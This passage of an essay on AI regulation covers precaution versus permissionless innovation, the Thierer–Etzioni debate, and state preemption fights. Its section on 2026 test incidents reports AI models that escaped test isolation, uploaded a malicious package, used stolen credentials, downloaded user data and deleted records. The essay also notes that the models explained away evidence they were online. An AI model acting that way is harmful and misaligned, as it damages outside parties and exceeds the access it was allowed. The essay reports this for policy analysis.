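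The rule conflicts with Thierer's exception for extreme cases, which requires a harm to be both "highly probable" and "catastrophic". The worse a harm would be, the less probable it needs to be to justify restriction. Waiting until a catastrophe is highly probable is therefore too late, unless the technology's benefits are comparably large.

The rule's threshold also depends on the restriction. Suppose *H* equals *B*, and a city trial would give up only a tenth of the benefit while avoiding nine-tenths of the harm. The threshold is then 50% for a ban but 10% for the trial, so a person can oppose a ban and support a trial on the same evidence.

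Better evidence can settle some disputes that the burden of proof would otherwise decide. For example, two officials might assess a product that has a 10% chance of being harmful. The first thinks the harm would be 4 times the benefit, so her threshold is 20%. The second thinks it would be 20 times the benefit, so his is about 5%. They can order a good test, which fails 90% of harmful products and 10% of safe ones, or a poor test, which fails 55% of harmful products and 45% of safe ones.

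| | Chance of harm if the product fails | Chance of harm if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Good test | 50% | 1% |
| Poor test | 12% | 8% |

After the good test, both officials allow a product that passes and restrict one that fails. After the poor test, the first official allows the product and the second restricts it, whatever the result. When nobody can test a technology well, people who disagree even moderately about the stakes can reach opposite decisions about whether to allow it, and the default determines whose decision takes effect.

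### When mistakes can teach

Trial and error is often a good test. When a driverless car enters a closed lane, cameras record it, and the company knows which software was running and can update every car. California restricted Waymo over similar incidents in May 2026. The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July, but its cars were entering construction zones again by November.

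Learning is much harder when nobody can trace the harm to its cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Wildavsky's followers can fairly point out that testing before release didn't reveal the fault, but using the tool didn't automatically reveal it either. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed looks like any other patient who got sick, so someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes to find the error.

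The harm also has to be small enough, or reversible enough, for people to recover and try again. A leaked medical record, for example, can't be made private again. An essay from AEI, a free-market think tank, applies Wildavsky to AI and argues that resilience requires "allowing parts of a system to face risks". Limiting the risk to parts of the system matters because one hospital can drop a bad tool while others learn from its experience, but if every hospital installs the tool in the same month, they all make the same mistake.

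Option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The International Center for Law & Economics uses it to argue that regulators should hold back while they know little about AI, since early rules often do more harm than good. That makes sense if a rule would be hard to repeal. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the same idea in 1974 to argue for caution about building on wilderness, because a government can allow building later but can't restore the wilderness. Option value favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo, which for some uses of AI is releasing the system rather than regulating it.

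### The internet as a precedent

Thierer and colleagues' main evidence for permitting new technologies by default was the American internet. The Clinton administration opened it to commerce in 1994. Two years later, Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. In 1997 the administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which recommended that "the private sector should lead" and that any necessary law should be minimal, predictable and simple. Europe, by contrast, adopted a directive in 1995 that restricted the collection and use of personal data. By 2015, 11 of the world's 20 leading internet companies were American and none came from the European Union.

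The comparison is weaker than it looks. The other nine companies came from China, Japan and South Korea, and China licenses websites and blocks many foreign ones. Thierer and colleagues also report a "growing consensus" that much of the gap between America and Europe is cultural, because Americans are more tolerant of failure. If so, copying American law would not produce the same result.

Section 230 is also an odd model for a policy that relies on remedies after harm occurs, because it stops many people from suing a website over a post that harmed them. The 2017 paper's ten-point checklist for policymakers recommends both expanding such immunities and relying on the common law to solve problems, even though each immunity reduces the number of problems the common law can solve.

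There is better evidence that European privacy law has reduced innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect partway through. They found that it drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps then fell by half. O'Sullivan and Thierer worry about this kind of unseen loss, and the study shows that researchers can sometimes measure it. But it estimates only *B* in the decision rule, not *H*, because the economists did not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

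Thierer still recommended the approach of the 1990s for AI when he later testified to a House subcommittee. Europe has meanwhile become less sure of its own approach. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recounts that the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it would revise its AI Act before all of it had taken effect. Observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision, so it is poor evidence that the Act had failed. The essay recommends AI rules based on "humility and continuous learning". Thierer and colleagues wanted something close to this from regulators, but they offered it as a reason to hold off on rules.

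### Are there only two choices?

Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who defend a mild form of precaution, object that the choice between precaution and permission is misleading. They have a point, since O'Sullivan and Thierer compare permission with a form of precaution that sets limits or bans beforehand, and permission looks better partly because that alternative is so blunt. AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* makes a related distinction from a position closer to O'Sullivan and Thierer's. Its author worries that some AI safety policies would impose detailed central control, but doesn't think concern for safety requires it.

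The 2017 paper is also less absolute than its slogan. Its checklist allows "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems", and the paper suggests that officials could study the riskier kinds of AI to decide what oversight those kinds need.

California's treatment of Waymo doesn't fit either label. The state let the company carry passengers, watched what happened, and acted on specific incidents before anyone was hurt. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and it can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It must show the state that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can again carry passengers on California's freeways without a driver.

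## Where did the two sides disagree, and can research be left unregulated?

Thierer thought he and Etzioni agreed more than the debate format suggested. In December 2018, he wrote on the blog Technology Liberation Front that both considered it a serious mistake to regulate AI in general, and that both preferred to look at particular applications and ask where government should step in. Etzioni's essay supports this. Neither man wanted a new agency for AI either, though for different reasons.

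### A single regulator for AI

Etzioni wrote that a single AI regulator "would probably be unworkable". He didn't say why, but he had noted that AI was already part of social media, cars and medical devices. One agency would have to understand all of them.

Thierer expected a new agency to add red tape. Federal agencies already oversaw driverless cars, drones and medical AI, so a robotics commission would give the same companies a second regulator to satisfy.

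He also feared *regulatory capture*, in which firms steer the agency that regulates them, often to keep out competitors. About 20 years earlier, he had a magazine poster on his office wall that showed America Online, Prodigy, CompuServe and Microsoft dominating online services. Visitors asked him whether anyone could ever end that dominance. Newcomers did, and Thierer thought the four companies would have sought protection from a Federal Internet Commission if one had existed.

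His evidence for capture was the record of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates one industry. Existing agencies can therefore be captured too, perhaps more easily, since an agency that deals with the same few firms for decades hears little from anyone else. A regulator for all of AI would hear from banks, hospitals and carmakers with conflicting interests. Capture is a more realistic worry for an agency that oversees only the most powerful models, because a handful of companies make them.

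The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that large firms may welcome rules because they can absorb costs that start-ups can't. Legislators can exempt small developers, but the cut-off may quickly go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that, months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a covered model, but this would also give the agency more of the discretion that Thierer distrusts.

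### Binding rules and the meaning of harm

Thierer said the debate became more contentious over what kind of intervention an application might need. Etzioni wanted binding rules, like those against exploding airbags and contaminated meat. Thierer preferred soft law, and one of his examples was the code of ethics of the ACM, the society that published the debate. Under the code, computing professionals should minimize threats to health, safety, personal security and privacy.

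Etzioni could have endorsed most of that. But the ACM can discipline only its own members, so a company that ignores the code risks little more than bad publicity. Soft law works best on companies that already want to behave well or have a reputation to protect.

Thierer also said that harm was challenging to define and measure. Etzioni agreed that it was hard to define, but he was thinking about rules for machines. A robot that follows the rule "Don't stab people" would refuse to vaccinate a child. Legislators, however, must decide which injuries justify a rule. For example, the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner might sell a map of someone's home. Etzioni considered this a good reason for a new privacy law. Such a sale falls well short of the catastrophe that Thierer later required for precaution, and a court might find no financial loss to compensate. The two could therefore agree on the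 facts of the sale but disagree about whether to regulate it.

### Why Etzioni exempted research

Etzioni's main reason for leaving research unregulated was international competition. The *Point* quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Etzioni concluded that research would continue whatever the United States did, so the country had to keep up or suffer economically and militarily.

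This argument doesn't separate research from applications very well. A country that invented the best AI but didn't use it in its factories and hospitals would lose much of the economic benefit. If competition is a reason to exempt research from regulation, it is also a reason to regulate applications lightly, as O'Sullivan and Thierer wanted.

Etzioni's point about definitions is stronger. AI once meant chess-playing machines, and the line between "dumb" and "smart" machines has kept moving since. A law on AI research would have to draw that line, while a law on driverless cars would only have to describe a car without a driver. But Etzioni doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because his proposed rules on disclosure and bias apply to any "AI".

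He also called his approach more practical but said little about why. Applications are probably easier to regulate because they have identifiable users and often an agency that already knows the industry. Research, as he noted, goes on in every country and at every leading technology company.

Etzioni seems to have assumed that research harms nobody until someone puts it to use. That assumption was reasonable in 2018, when a failed experiment usually produced an inaccurate program.

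### Models with many uses

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model with many uses, most of which its developer didn't choose. The models behind today's chatbots are examples. A company that sells access to one is no longer just doing research, but it hasn't chosen a specific application either.

Suppose a bank and a clinic build services on the same model, which sometimes invents facts. If governments regulate only uses, the bank's regulator may find the fault in loan decisions and the clinic's regulator may find it in medical records, but neither has clear authority over the one company that can fix the model. A criminal who uses the model to write malicious software may not belong to a regulated industry.

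The European Union and California have responded by regulating the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds one of the most capable models must assess what harm the model could do and take steps to limit it. According to Winter and Bullock, the Act's Code of Practice calls for each developer to write a safety framework and report on how each model complies with it. Some of these documents go to the AI Office, which enforces the rules. California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their policies for preventing catastrophes. It also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks.

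Bronwyn Howell, a fellow at the think tank AEI, argued for continuing to regulate uses of AI. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that regulators designed their risk frameworks for an older kind of AI, which finds patterns in large data sets, and that these frameworks suit language models badly. Howell expected rules for specific applications to work better. A hospital knows its patients and can test a model on their records, while the developer can't foresee everything a hospital might ask of it. But some dangers, such as a model's ability to break into computers, exist whoever uses the model, and a rule for hospitals won't contain them.

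Winter and Bullock take an intermediate position. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Developers would report on their models and submit to audits, and whistleblowers would get more protection. Some stricter rules could take effect only if a specified danger appeared.

They accept much of the libertarian case, including the complaint that governments overregulated nuclear power stations. But they note that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and they think a sufficiently powerful AI could have comparable military importance. They also object to waiting for proof of danger, because an agency needs years to hire experts and set up secure testing.

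Their best argument is that reporting takes little work. They estimate that under a rule the federal government proposed and then abandoned, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Even a small chance of preventing serious harm would justify that. Audits would be more burdensome, as they admit, and an outside auditor would see trade secrets. Their plan also goes beyond the limit Etzioni set, since developers would have to report on models still under development. But it would leave researchers free to decide what to study.

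### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported similar incidents later that month. By September it had found four, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

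In each case, a Claude model was taking a hacking test built by an outside partner. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

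Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they had done or had pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise. It believed the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

Etzioni had anticipated this kind of behaviour. In the Point, he imagined telling an AI to free up space on a hard disk, only for it to delete a doctoral thesis he hadn't yet backed up. He warned that an AI will pursue its goal whether or not its owner likes the consequences. He didn't consider that an AI still in the laboratory might harm strangers in this way.

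The incidents are a serious problem for exempting all research from regulation, because the harm came from testing rather than customers' use. But Anthropic runs such tests before release to learn what its models can do, and a law that made them difficult would leave developers and regulators knowing less about the models. A narrower rule could require developers to isolate dangerous tests, much as governments regulate how laboratories handle smallpox but not what biologists may think or write about it.

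Isolation would not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took unauthorized actions online. A rule for such tests would also need to specify where the model may go and who must monitor it.

### Does the European research exemption apply?

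The EU's AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models before they are put on the market or into service, but it still covers testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that lawyers and legislators disagreed about a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but didn't.

The European Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the exemption could not create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental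 agent was operating in the real world.

The Commission's reading would bring these incidents under the Act, but it might also catch a lot of harmless work. If every internal test counts as putting a model on the market, little remains of the exemption. Researchers had this worry before the incidents. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argued that the Act often fails to account for how AI research works, despite its exceptions for science. Uuk's reading is easier to defend. It would end the exemption when the model reaches someone else's computer, whatever the developer intended.

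Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let it penalize the companies for how they prepared without deciding whether the tests themselves fall under the Act.

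### Would existing law be enough?

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who break into computers intentionally, and a company that believed its test was offline probably did not intend a break-in. That weakens one possible defense of permissionless innovation, that hacking is already illegal and victims can sue. Etzioni's rule that "the AI did it" is no excuse would make the company responsible for the model's actions, but it doesn't settle whether the model's apparent intentions count as the company's.

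A negligence claim fits better, because a careful company would have checked the connection. It might still fail, since American courts often refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. Even so, the threat of lawsuits gives developers some reason to isolate their tests, and the victims here could at least identify a company to sue.

They could do so because the companies told them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. Someone who doesn't know that an AI entered their system, or whose AI it was, can't sue. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web about the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A duty to report incidents would therefore make remedies after the fact work better. O'Sullivan and Thierer relied on such remedies,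 so they would have reason to support a reporting duty even though it is a rule set in advance.

### The authors and the fight over state laws

Etzioni has since stepped down as head of the Allen Institute and co-founded Vercept, a company that makes AI agents. He also ran a nonprofit that built tools for detecting faked media before the 2024 American elections. In 2026 he told GeekWire that AI agents were still "power tools", not a new digital species, which fits his earlier view that their owners and makers are responsible for what they do. He also called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare", because its agents ran on people's own machines, could access private information, and read text that nobody controlled. Moltbook is a public product, so his 2018 scheme would have let governments regulate it.

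Thierer moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, and shifted his focus from a possible federal agency to state legislation. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group in April that legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months. He wanted Congress to override state laws that interfere with interstate commerce in AI. Failing that, he proposed a temporary ban on certain new AI rules to give companies room to experiment and officials time to study the problems. Existing laws would still apply.

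Most bills fail, so the number of bills overstates the burden. *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that shares Thierer's outlook, put the number of measures adopted that year at roughly 100. A company that operates nationally could still face conflicting definitions and duties, which would be hardest for start-ups to handle.

A ban on new rules fits poorly with Thierer's faith in trial and error, though, since states can learn from each other's mistakes. Colorado's retreat from its AI Act is an example. He also wanted the ban to cover, at a minimum, state rules on the power of the most advanced models. If it also blocked reporting duties, officials would have less information during the learning period. Sebastien Laye, writing in the Examiner, opposed the spread of state laws but wanted the few companies that train the largest models to publish safety protocols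 and report critical incidents.

Congress came close to adopting a moratorium that summer. A large budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. An essay in Tech Policy Press later defended a narrower ban like Thierer's, limited to rules for developers, but conceded that AI might enable harms that no existing law covers.

The Trump administration then tried to override state laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC denies that the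 president or the FTC has this power. The FTC is the first agency Etzioni named to apply his guidelines. Relying on existing agencies avoids having to build a new one, but their priorities can change with the administration.

Only Congress can settle the matter by statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

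Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.
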